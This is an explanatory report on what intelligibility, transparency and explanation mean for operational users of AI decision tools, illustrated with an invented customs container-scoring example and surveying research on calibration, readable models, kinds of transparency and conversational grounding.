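# Intelligibility, transparency and explanation for the operational users of AI systems

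## AI advice at work: the users, the decision and the basic terms

Operational users of AI systems act on a system's output as part of their job but did not build the system. Examples include a clinician who reads a probability of cancer beside a scan and a bank investigator who reviews payments that software has marked as suspicious. Suppliers often promise these users systems that are "intelligible", "transparent" or "explainable". Researchers use these words in several senses, and one of them can apply to a system when the others do not.

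The *deployer*, the organisation that puts a system into use and answers for that use, must decide what has to be true before its staff act on a model's output. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, lists doubts encountered in the field, including "Do we really need AI?" and "How do I know whether this AI is any good?" *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) gives a partial answer for finance, based on interviews in which twenty professionals ranked accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, and said ease of understanding decided whether colleagues took up a tool at all. The sample is small and leans towards European institutions under strict rules, and the study records what professionals ask for,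 which may differ from what improves their decisions.

Even an accurate and lawful system will sometimes be wrong, so its users need to be able to tell when to follow its advice and when to reject it. *Over-reliance* means accepting the advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right.

### An invented example: scoring shipments at a port

In this invented case, a customs service at a large seaport buys a tool that scores arriving containers for inspection. For each container, the tool reads the customs declaration and returns a number between 0 and 1. Customs analysts, working in shifts, see the high-scoring containers in a queue and have about ten minutes for each. They can release the container, ask the importer for papers or order a physical inspection, which occupies a team for half a day and delays the goods. The analyst signs the decision. Analysts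 can also read police bulletins, telephone the carriers and draw on what they remember of last month's consignments, but the tool receives none of this information.

Real customs services are buying similar tools. Tunisia's tool considers the type of goods, country of origin, declared value, import history and trader's profile, according to iAfrica. Nigeria aims to halve its physical cargo checks with AI profiling, according to Baker McKenzie's *South Africa customs authorities accelerate modernisation through AI* (2026). The World Customs Organization's *Detailed Report on the Adoption of AI and ML in Customs* (2026) lists risk assessment and fraud detection among the main applications.

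### Models, features and predictions

A machine-learning *model* is a mathematical rule for turning inputs into an output, which a computer works out from examples. Each input is a *feature*, which at the port might be the declared value per kilogram or the number of earlier shipments by the same importer. The *label* is the thing to predict, here whether an inspection found something wrong. During *training*, a program adjusts the model until its outputs fit the known labels of past shipments well. Google, in its introduction for developers, calls the next stage *inference*, when the finished model is applied to a case without a label, such as an unopened container. The output is a *prediction*, even though it concerns what is in the container now, not what will happen later.

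The port's model therefore contains associations between features and past findings, but no explanation for them. Only opened containers have labels, so the training records describe the shipments that earlier analysts chose to open. If those analysts rarely opened refrigerated goods, the model has little data on them, and the score may not show this.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is a poor guide when the event is rare. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of an event that happened on 25 days in a century. A model that predicted "no" every day would be 99.93% accurate but would never catch the event. Suppose that, of every 10,000 containers at the port, 20 hide contraband and the tool flags 100, including 15 of those 20. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are right, is 15%, and its *recall*, the share of the contraband that it catches, is 75%.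 Someone at headquarters may reasonably call that a good tool, but the analyst on shift gets 85 false alarms for every 15 finds.

### What a confidence score means

Many models attach a *confidence score* to each prediction, a number meant to be the probability that the prediction is right. If the port's tool works this way, a container with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of containing something wrong, and one with a score of 0.1 is 90% likely to be clean. The scores can be read this way only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every level of confidence c. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the simple case of ten predictions made at confidence 0.7. Seven should turn out right, and a model that gets only four right is miscalibrated at that level.

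The result for one container cannot show whether its score of 0.7 was justified. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of many predictions together, because accuracy has no meaning for one case. An analyst who sees a handful of such scores in a shift cannot check their calibration from experience, so the deployer has to check it from the records. A common measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

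Language models, which produce text, can also state how confident they are when asked. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The study was preregistered, meaning that they fixed the analysis in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. When the models guessed a person's age at death to within one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability of being right was 9.6%. On easy questions, most models were underconfident. Newer models may do better, but this pattern is a problem for operational users, who are most likely to want advice on hard cases.

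### Readable models, black boxes and explanations added afterwards

Suppose the port's tool were a short list of rules. If the importer has fewer than three earlier shipments and the declared value is under half the usual price, inspect; otherwise, if the route passes through a port on the watch list, ask for papers; otherwise, release. An analyst could read this in a minute, apply it by hand and notice what it leaves out. Such a tool is an *intelligible model*, one that a person can read and check directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such models as constrained in form and says that no single definition could suit every field. The constraint might be that the model is short, that it is additive (each feature contributes its own points to a total), or that the score never falls as the number of past offences rises.

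A *black-box model* is one whose workings a person cannot follow, because the calculation is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. A purchasing contract can give the customs service access to a secret rule list, but it cannot make a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers understandable. Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts consult in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors but leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to factor that in themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it is missing.

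Suppliers often offer a *post-hoc explanation* with a black box, which is an account of the output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. At the port, it might be a line beside the score reading "low declared value, new importer". The rule list is the calculation itself, but this line is a second account of a calculation that the analyst cannot see, and it may not match. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Rudin notes that an explanatory model which agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Rudin is arguing for readable models, but people who favour black boxes have just as much need to distinguish an explanation from the calculation.

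### Operational users and the people around them

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system. Applied to the port, they come out like this:

| Role | Relation to the system | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds or owns it | The supplier and its engineers |
| Operator | Enters inputs, receives outputs | The analyst on shift |
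| Executor | Makes the decision that the output informs | The same analyst, or a shift supervisor for large seizures |
| Decision-subject | Bears the effects of the decision | The importer |
| Data-subject | Has personal data in the training records | Traders named in old declarations |
| Examiner | Audits or investigates | Internal auditors, or an appeal lawyer |

Operational users are the operators and executors. These can be different people, as in a military scenario from Tomsett and colleagues where analysts run the system and a mission commander gives the order. One person can also hold several roles, and *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role lists for treating roles as fixed. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who validates every output before anyone acts on it, from one "on the loop", who watches the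 system and can stop it. The port's analysts are in the loop for the containers in their queue. If low-scoring containers clear automatically, the analysts are at best on the loop for those.

Operational users have less time than most of the others in the table. A developer can leave an analysis running overnight, but the financial crime investigators in Evite and colleagues' interviews had targets of one to three days per case. One interviewee summed up users' attitude as "I don't have time for bad information". Time pressure also changes how people treat advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on ambulance crews, cites studies in which people relied more on the AI's suggestion when they had little time to observe the situation beforehand, and were less likely to accept it blindly when they had enough time afterwards.

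Operational users also have sources of information other than the AI, often too many. Dstl describes intelligence analysts who receive a constant flow of material that varies in form, speed and truthfulness, and who draw on practised judgement that they cannot easily put into rules. Such knowledge can be a good reason to overrule a system. *AI and senior managers*, a guide from CREST, a UK research centre on security threats, describes clinicians who reject a recommendation because it would lead to a dangerous treatment, even though it is "correct" on the system's data. In CREST's *Why AI systems need to explain themselves*, the psychologist and engineer Chris Baber reports that a person with no other source should accept an AI recommendation only when its confidence exceeds 94%. That figure comes from a simulation of one kind of decision, so deployers should not adopt it as a threshold.

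*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "expert users" for clinicians and remote pilots, who are not directly affected by the system's predictions but may be legally and morally accountable for acting on them. CREST's guide places accountability for the process with its managers, not with users or developers. The two positions are compatible in principle, since managers can answer for choosing the tool and the procedure while the analyst answers for the decision about the container. They conflict when an analyst follows a low score and the container turns out to hold cocaine, so a customs service would do well to settle beforehand who is accountable for what.

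*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that auditors and regulators ask for formal documentation, which may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that, in practice, the main users of explanations of single predictions were engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release.

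### From expert systems to language models

This difficulty predates the current success of machine learning. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, engineers built *expert systems*, programs that imitated specialist reasoning in fields such as medicine and geology by applying written rules, and that could print a trace of their steps. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) reports that developers found these traces hard to interpret and that users mostly could not follow them, because the steps did not resemble the way a human specialist thinks. Researchers then began to rebuild the rules around reasoning that experts would recognise, but the boom in expert systems was nearly over and the work had little influence.

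Deep neural networks revived the issue in the 2010s and made it harder, because a network consists of numbers and has no rules to print. Some researchers try to expose parts of the network's inner workings, for instance by marking the regions of an image that most affected the output. Others construct an explanation afterwards, for example by showing similar past cases. Preece and colleagues suggest that developers tend to prefer seeing the inner workings and users tend to prefer explanations made afterwards, though they admit that they may be overgeneralising.

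Older kinds of model are still in use. Evite and colleagues describe banks that keep scorecards and decision trees for regulated lending, where auditors must be able to read them, and use complex models to detect fraud. Some banks now also use a language model to rewrite technical explanations as prose for call-centre staff. This creates a new risk that the text will be fluent but not match the underlying model. Intelligence work has a similar mixture. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the British government, counts both machine-learning analysis and the output of language models as "AI-enriched intelligence".

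### Three ideas and the steps of the decision

The printed trace of an expert system was entirely open to view, and its users still could not follow it. That is reason enough to keep three ideas apart:

- *Intelligibility* is how far a given person can grasp what a system knows, how it reaches its outputs and how these would change with the inputs.
- *Transparency* is how far a system's mechanism, its current state or the facts about its making are open to view.
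- *Explanation as common ground*, which Baber and colleagues developed for CREST, is the exchange through which two parties come to agree on which features of a situation matter and why.

At the port, the supplier could make the tool more transparent by publishing its code. An analyst who can say how the score would change if the declared value doubled finds the tool intelligible, at least in that respect. Common ground is shared between parties. An analyst who knows that a dock strike has diverted half the week's ships may dispute that an unusual route is suspicious, and needs some way to raise the point. The same analyst later has to justify the decision to a manager, and Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, expect the manager to need a different explanation from the one the analyst needs.

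A deployer that takes all this seriously has seven things to do, in roughly this order:

1. Find out who must understand what, for which decision and in how much time.
2. Choose the model, and in particular decide between an intelligible model and a black box with explanations added.
3. Check that any explanations are faithful to the model.
4. Read the supplier's documentation against the law and the relevant standards.
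5. Design what users see on the screen, and what they can ask or dispute.
6. Test with real users whether their decisions improve.
7. Decide whether to deploy, and monitor the system in use.

The order is not strict. If the port's analysts accept wrong scores in testing as readily with explanations as without them, the customs service has to revisit the screen design and possibly the choice of model.

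## What researchers mean by intelligibility and transparency

A customs service that writes "the tool must be intelligible and transparent" into a contract has not yet told the supplier what to build, because each word has several senses. A small example will show where they part. Suppose the supplier offers the port an additive score that an analyst could work out on paper:

| Condition | Points |
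|---|---|
| Declared value is under half the usual price (v) | +4 |
| Importer has fewer than three earlier shipments (n) | +3 |
| Route index is above 0.8 (r) | +2 |
| Customs has fined the importer in the past five years (f) | −2 |

The total is S = 4v + 3n + 2r − 2f, where v, n, r and f each equal 1 if their condition holds and 0 otherwise. Containers with 5 points or more go into the analysts' queue, and the rest clear automatically. The supplier derived the points from the port's past inspections. It buys the route index, a number between 0 and 1, from a shipping-data company that does not publish its method.

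### What a system shows its user

The sense closest to daily work comes from Bellotti and Edwards's *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001). They wrote about *context-aware systems*, which sense their surroundings and act on what they sense, such as an office network that redirects a worker's phone calls from room to room. In their sense, such a system is intelligible if it can show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. "Knows" covers both what the sensors register and what the software infers from that.

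Their everyday example is a thermostat that displays the temperature the air conditioning is set to reach. If the room is hot although the setting is reasonable, the occupant can work out that something has broken. If the thermostat had no display, or the occupant didn't know where it was, the air conditioning would run as well as before, but the occupant could no longer tell a fault from a bad setting.

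Bellotti and Edwards think users need this because designers cannot build in everything that affects what the system should do. An air conditioner can measure 22 degrees, but it cannot detect that this is too warm for someone who has just come back from a run. Meeting-room software can register that a manager and an assistant are in the same room, but not whether the manager trusts the assistant with her notes. In such cases the system has to defer to a person, who can decide well only if they understand what it is about to do and why. The port's analyst who knows about the dock strike is in the same position.

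From this they derive four design principles:

1. Inform the user of what the system can currently do and how it interprets the situation.
2. Give feedback, before an action ("What will happen if I do this?") as well as after it.
3. Disclose who is acting and what they are doing, above all where people share restricted information.
4. Leave control with the user, over the system and over other people's actions that affect the user.

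The third principle serves accountability, the other half of their title. One of the two researchers learned that an experimental office system had recorded her movements before she volunteered to use it. Under the fourth, the system should involve the user more as doubt grows about what the user wants. If the doubt is slight, an easy way to correct the system is enough. If it is significant, the system should ask for confirmation, and if the system has no real basis for a guess, it should offer choices. By that reasoning, the port's automatic clearance is acceptable only if a total under 5 leaves little doubt and an analyst can easily call a container back.

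The card of points is not enough to judge the port's score by this definition, because the same points could be shown on screen in different ways. The tool would be intelligible in Bellotti and Edwards's sense if the screen showed which conditions applied, which price list supplied the "usual price", how old that list is and what will happen to the container if the analyst does nothing, but not if it showed only the total. Their essay is based on design experience and includes no experiment. They also predicted that systems relying on clever machine interpretation of thin data about a situation would fail, which now looks wrong because people use such systems every day. The requirement for intelligibility does not depend on that prediction, and if anything, users need to know what a system has inferred even more when it infers a great deal.

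### Terms that a reader can inspect

Machine learning researchers applied the word to the model's form rather than the system's display. They called a model intelligible if a reader could examine its terms one at a time and see what each contributes. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, illustrate this with an additive model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It has 56 terms, each of which a doctor can view as a graph. The predicted risk rises steeply after age 67, as one would expect, but a history of asthma lowers it. Caruana and colleagues, who had trained the model, checked the data and concluded that asthma patients probably did better because hospitals treated them early and aggressively. The model would therefore have underestimated the danger to an asthmatic who had not yet had that care. Because the asthma term was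 visible, a doctor could notice the problem and set the term to zero.

The port's card has a term like the asthma term. It subtracts 2 points if the importer has been fined, so a fined importer's container with a suspiciously low price and an odd route drops from 6 points to 4 and never reaches an analyst. Suppose the police already search fined importers' containers at the port of loading, so inspections on arrival rarely find anything. The −2 then fits the records, but it would become dangerous if the police stopped searching. An analyst who reads the card can see that the −2 is strange, but somebody has to go back to the records to find out why it is there, as Caruana and colleagues did.

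Three of the card's four terms meet this standard, but the route index does not, because nobody at the port can say what goes into it.

### Predicting what a change would do

Weld and Bansal propose that a model is intelligible to the degree that a human user can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. They prefer this to the stricter criterion of *simulatability*, which requires that a person be able to work out the output itself. Anyone who can work out the output for every input can also find the effect of a change by comparing the outputs before and after it, but someone who can predict the effect of a change can't necessarily work out the output. Their example is a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative by adding up evidence from thousands of words. No reader could do that addition mentally, but a reader can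 look up the weight of any one word and immediately see how leaving it out would change the total.

An analyst can say immediately that, on the port's card, a correction to the declared value removes 4 points whatever the other conditions are. The route index is harder to reason about, because the analyst knows that crossing 0.8 adds 2 points but not which detour would push a ship across it. Whether the second half of the definition is met also depends on the person, since headquarters may have the authority to change the −2 and the analyst on shift does not.

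Weld and Bansal acknowledge that users who are unsure what a term means cannot ask sensible what-if questions about it, and that a model with too many features can overwhelm users even if every term is clear. A further limit follows from the definition, since an analyst who predicts the score perfectly may still know little about what is in the container.

### Performing better after reading the rules

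In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three criteria for grading learning programs, based partly on what people gain from them. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes these criteria. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as written rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches those rules to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data on their own. Muggleton and colleagues place most of modern machine learning at the weak level, and they knew of no earlier attempt to show that a program had met the ultra-strong criterion.

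To test for it, they used a measure inspired by schoolchildren's reading tests. The *comprehensibility* of a set of rules P for a group of people S, written C(S, P), is the average accuracy with which members of S classify new cases using P, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. Comprehensibility therefore depends on the group as well as the rules.

In their main experiment, 43 cognitive science students had to work out when a reaction was exothermic in an invented chemistry problem. The correct rule had the same structure as "is a grandparent of", but the unfamiliar names hid this. One group of 22 first tried to find the rule from examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and one was right. Without that student, the group averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7. The students then read the rules that a learning program called Metagol had found, and their average rose to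 5.24. The other 21 students, who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33, not significantly different from 5.24. Practice on the first round of questions therefore cannot account for most of the gain.

The result is clear but narrow. All the students had a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in. The rules were also exactly right, because the experimenters had built the problem around them, and Muggleton and colleagues note that the effect can be expected only where the machine learning is effective. A customs tool's rules would be wrong some of the time, and an analyst who applied them faithfully would make the same mistakes.

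An earlier experiment with 78 students provides evidence against the common practice of judging a model intelligible because it has few lines. The students read definitions of family relations. The definition of "great-grandparent" took eight lines in one version and that of "ancestor" took four, but "ancestor" refers back to itself, and students scored lowest on it. Students who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 3.08 for those who named it incorrectly. Recognising the relation may have helped them answer, though Muggleton and colleagues admit that being good at answering may instead have helped them recognise it.

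Other experiments they summarise also suggest that researchers have to test whether people understand a model, rather than infer it from the model's form. In one, participants ranked decision trees as more understandable than lists of rules. In another, participants solved problems faster and more accurately with decision tables than with the other formats tested. Lim and colleagues (2009) tested the kind of context-aware systems Bellotti and Edwards had in mind, and found that people who were shown why a system had acted understood it better and trusted it more.

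The port's card may or may not meet Michie's highest criterion. To find out, the customs service could give the card to half its analysts and a stack of past inspections to the other half, then score both groups on new containers whose contents it knows. Experienced analysts might do no better with the card than without it, in which case the card would fail the criterion even though all of them could read it.

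### Lipton's three levels of transparency

Researchers have also used "transparency" in different senses. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) first describes it loosely as the opposite of being a black box, then distinguishes the transparency of the whole model, of its parts, and of the procedure that trained it.

For Lipton, transparency at the level of the whole model means simulatability. A person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that no family of models is inherently readable. A long rule list, a deep decision tree or a linear model with a great many features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree may also be enormous while each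 case follows a short path through it, so a person could simulate any one prediction without holding the whole model in mind.

*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. Lipton warns against taking such explanations at face value, even in a linear model, because a term's weight depends on which other features the model includes. The association between flu vaccination and the risk of flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the port's −2 for a past fine might well turn positive if the supplier added a condition for containers that the police had already searched.

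*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. He adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

The port's card is simulatable, since an analyst can add four small numbers in a few seconds. It is not fully decomposable, because of the route index. Its algorithmic transparency depends on how the supplier set the points, which the analyst never sees. If the supplier fitted them by a standard linear method, a statistician can say what will happen when they are refitted next year, but nobody can say this if someone at the supplier adjusted them by hand until they looked sensible.

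The route index also illustrates a trade-off that Lipton describes. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of a deep network, and it loses decomposability as a result. A deep network usually works on raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something to the user. A supplier can make a model look simple by moving the complexity into an input, and a buyer who examines only the formula will miss it.

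Simulatability and decomposability both depend on what a person can follow, so they belong with intelligibility as defined earlier. Only access to the parameters and the training method counts as transparency in the narrower sense.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) examines transparency in the software that scientists use. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, detect 600 million particle collisions each second and have to discard all but about 100, and some dislike leaving the sorting to an algorithm they cannot check. Creel distinguishes three things a person might know about such a program. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm.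 *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one particular occasion, with the hardware and data in use.

One kind of transparency does not guarantee another. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew exactly which mathematical model they wanted, and two standard software packages offered it. When they compared the packages' results, they found coding errors that had gone unnoticed in their field. Knowing the algorithm had not helped them see these errors. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can alter stored data in mid-flight, and inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Creel puts the risk scores that courts use in the same class. Some rely on the number of earlier arrests, in a country where the chance of arrest for the same offence differs by race. To find the bias, a defendant would have to know how officials collected the data and how the software uses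 them.

The card gives the port functional transparency but does not settle whether it has the other two kinds. If the field for earlier shipments is blank and the code reads the blank as zero, an established importer gains 3 points because of a clerical omission. The formula on the card does not rule this out. If the price list failed to update on Tuesday night, every score on Wednesday would still follow the published rules, but many would be wrong. To understand Wednesday's queue, an analyst would need run transparency, which means a record of the data and software version used for each score.

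Creel objects to Lipton's simulatability, arguing that following one input through to its output does not make the whole model transparent. A huge program may have one simple path, such as one that leads straight to an error message. The objection matters little for the port's card, which has only 16 combinations of conditions, six of which reach 5 points. An analyst could quickly check them all. It matters for larger tools, because a supplier can always choose a case that is easy to follow for the demonstration.

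Creel's scheme leaves a gap for operational users because she explicitly sets aside opacity caused by concealment or by people's inability to understand the information they receive. She does this to focus on the problems of skilled creators and users. An engineer could therefore have all three kinds of transparency while the analyst on shift had none.

### Sources of opacity, and the limits of disclosure

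Jenna Burrell, in a 2016 paper that Creel quotes, includes those neglected cases when she distinguishes three sources of opacity. First, companies and states keep some systems secret. Second, many readers lack the technical training to understand code. Third, machine learning calculates over so many dimensions at once that its calculations do not match the way people reason, even experts with full access. Rudin's two kinds of black box, the secret and the complicated, correspond to the first and third sources, and Burrell adds the reader's lack of training.

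Her division is practical because each source calls for a different remedy. Granting access ends secrecy, and a course can help a reader who lacks training. If the problem is scale, the deployer has to choose a simpler model or find another way to check the complicated one. Scale does not make the card opaque. The route index is opaque because of secrecy and perhaps scale, but the customs service cannot know whether scale contributes until the data company discloses its method.

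Many people use "transparency" to mean the disclosure of code, data or documents. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford object to the assumption that seeing a system amounts to knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They present ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. They doubt that black boxes can always be opened, and that opening them would be enough to understand and govern algorithmic systems. They also sketch a different typology of accountability that starts from those limitations. Their argument is critical and historical and includes no measurements, so a deployer cannot learn from it how often disclosure fails.

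Transparency might fail at the port. If the customs service published the card, an importer with only two earlier shipments would learn why its containers keep being stopped, but would have no way to contest the 3 points. An analyst who thinks the −2 is absurd can see it every day but has nobody to tell. A smuggler, however, could immediately use the card to avoid 4 points by declaring 51% of the usual price. Lipton describes a similar problem with credit scores, which borrowers can improve by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming more likely to repay. This is a reason to give the card to analysts and auditors but not to the public, so a buyer who asks for transparency should say who should get the information.

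### Whether the words name one problem

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, complain that researchers use many keywords interchangeably without defining them. They list seventeen of the most common, including "intelligibility", "transparency", "comprehensibility", "observability" and "sensemaking". The definitions above support their complaint. Lipton classes decomposability as a kind of transparency, and says it is the same property that Lou and colleagues, who worked on additive models, call intelligibility. Laws, technical standards and engineers who design operators' displays add further definitions.

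Even researchers who compare the terms carefully disagree about how they correspond. Sokol and Flach compare Lipton's levels with those of David Marr, who held that one can understand a visual system through the problem it solves, the procedure it uses or its physical hardware. They match simulatability to the hardware level. Creel also draws on Marr, but she treats simulatability as a version of structural transparency and matches the hardware level to run transparency. The word "functional" also has different meanings. Creel uses it for knowledge of the algorithm. In a scheme by Kulesza and colleagues, which Sokol and Flach adopt, a functional understanding of a lamp is knowing that the switch turns it on, without knowing the mechanism.

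In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif traces part of the trouble to two ambiguities. Authors use "transparent" and "opaque" sometimes for the computational elements of an AI model and sometimes for the model itself. They also use the words sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the person trying to know something about it. The second ambiguity is worse for a deployer, because a supplier who means the system can truthfully call the port's card transparent while an analyst who has never seen the card truthfully calls the tool opaque.

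The philosopher Maya Krishnan draws a more radical conclusion in a paper that *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises for a general audience. She challenges the common belief that machine learning has a "black box problem" at all. She argues that "interpretable" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they are of little use in solving the problems that made people ask for interpretability, such as discrimination and unjustified decisions. Understanding the algorithm is one possible way to deal with those problems, and people who treat the lack of understanding as the problem itself overlook the other ways.

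This argument has some merit. The customs service could find out whether the port's score treats importers from some countries unfairly by inspecting a random sample of containers and comparing the score's error rates by country. It could do this without reading the card, which might not reveal any unfairness anyway.

Those who defend the terms mostly accept Krishnan's criticism but reject her solution. Lipton had already concluded that a claim about interpretability is meaningless without a specific definition, but he saw this as a reason to supply one. Sokol and Flach reserve "explainability" for what leads a person to understanding. They distinguish it from transparency, which may not lead to understanding if, for example, the transparent model is a very large decision tree.

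Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, answer Krishnan with a single definition in which the explainer, audience and purpose must be filled in. A system is explainable by someone, to an audience, to the extent that this person can give the audience the information it needs to draw the inferences that the purpose requires. They hold that "more explainable" has no well-defined meaning without an audience and a purpose. In their everyday example, Mo understands a fridge perfectly well for keeping food fresh, but not at all when it breaks. They also cite a hospital team that built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how the team had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They did not want an account of what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same.

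In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote also ties opacity in medical machine learning to purposes, but he specifies them in advance. He considers opacity a problem insofar as it undermines confidence that a model will work beyond its original data, or worsens the decisions clinicians and machines make together. This is narrower than Nyrup and Robinson's definition and easier to apply. Their definition leaves the purpose open, so someone could choose a convenient one. For example, headquarters could call the port's tool explainable because analysts can use it to justify a decision to an importer, when the analysts actually need to notice its mistakes.

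The disagreement with Krishnan is about whether some purposes can be served only by understanding. Deciding whether to discount a score seems to be one such purpose for an analyst on shift. Suppose a container has 5 points and has come by an unusual route, and the analyst knows that a dock strike explains the detour. The analyst should discount the score only if it already counts the route. In that case, the strike explains 2 of the 5 points and the container belongs below the threshold. Otherwise, the strike is irrelevant. The analyst cannot learn from the tool's error rate, however carefully measured, whether this container's score counts the route. Krishnan's argument is therefore good advice for auditors, who deal with many cases together, but weaker for people who have to combine a score with what they know about one case.

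### What a buyer could test

A customs service can avoid most of the confusion by replacing the two words in its contract with a sentence that states who must be able to do what. Muggleton and colleagues ran a version of the test listed in their row of the table. The other tests are suggestions that follow from the definitions.

| Sense | What it is a property of | Who judges | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
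| Showing what the system knows, how, and what it is doing (Bellotti and Edwards) | The system, including its display | The user, during the task | Stop users mid-task, ask what the tool has registered and will do next, and compare their answers with its logs |
| Terms that a reader can inspect, or decomposability (Lipton) | The model's form and its inputs | Someone who knows the subject | Have a specialist say in plain words what each input and term means, and count the failures |
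| Predicting the effect of a change (Weld and Bansal) | The model in relation to a user | The user | Alter one feature of a case and ask which way, and how far, the output will move |
| Better performance after reading the rules (Muggleton and colleagues) | The rules in relation to a group of people | An experimenter | Compare people who read the rules with people who study the data, on new cases |
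| Simulatability (Lipton) | The whole model, in relation to a person and a time limit | A person with the inputs and parameters | Have the person work out several outputs by hand, against the clock |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | The training procedure | A statistician | Look for a proof that training reaches one solution |
| Functional transparency (Creel) | Knowledge of the algorithm | An engineer | Ask for the rules in general terms and check them against fresh outputs |
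| Structural transparency (Creel) | Knowledge of the code | An engineer | Plant a fault in a copy and see whether the engineer can find it |
| Run transparency (Creel) | Knowledge of one run, with its data and hardware | An auditor | Reproduce last Wednesday's scores from the stored records |
| Freedom from secrecy, lack of training and excessive scale (Burrell) | The relation between owner, reader and model | The reader, with an expert for comparison | Give the reader access, then training, and see whether either helps |
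| Disclosure (Ananny and Crawford, as critics) | The conduct of the organisation that holds the information | An outsider, such as a regulator | Request the documents, then check whether anyone can use them to get an error corrected |

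## Explanation as reaching common ground, and how it differs

An analyst could pass every test of intelligibility and still reject the port's card. The card lowers the score of an importer with a past fine, but the analyst may think a fine should raise it. The analyst and the supplier can both state exactly what the −2 does but disagree about why a fine matters. They lack common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that two parties share and believe they share.

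### How people check that they understand each other

The idea comes from the study of conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that saying something is not enough to add it to common ground. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She misses the end of the question and repeats "have a car?", and she answers only after he says yes. Although he had uttered the question, he had not managed to ask it until she checked what he said.

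A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. In the *presentation* phase the speaker says something, and in the *acceptance* phase the listener gives evidence of having understood it. Clark and Brennan call this process *grounding*. It is complete when both parties believe the listener has understood the speaker "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

The absence of a complaint is weak evidence of understanding, because a listener may not have noticed the remark, or may have heard it correctly but misunderstood it. People therefore look for positive signs, such as a nod, steady attention or a reply that fits what came before. They look for more evidence when exact wording matters. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

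Much decision software stops after the presentation phase. Suppose the software at a port displays "low declared value, new importer" beside a score, and the analyst clicks "accept". The click shows that the analyst noticed the box, but not that they read the line or knew that "new" means fewer than three earlier shipments. If the analyst then checked whether the importer used to trade under another name, that would be much better evidence of understanding.

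Two parties can also set different standards for how much understanding is enough. Clark and Brennan describe a father who keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood the rules of a game, long after the child is satisfied. A manager who has to defend a seizure may likewise set a stricter standard than the analyst.

### Situation models and relevance

Baber and colleagues applied this idea to AI systems as part of a project that CREST dates to 2019–2020. Their framework has an explainer and an *explainee*, the person who receives the explanation. It works as follows:

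1. A situation S has many features, f₁, f₂, …, fₙ.
2. Each party attends to some of them. This selection is the party's *situation model*, S₁ for the explainer and S₂ for the explainee.
3. Each party has a reason for attending to those features. This is the party's definition of *relevance*, R₁ or R₂, and it depends on experience and goals.
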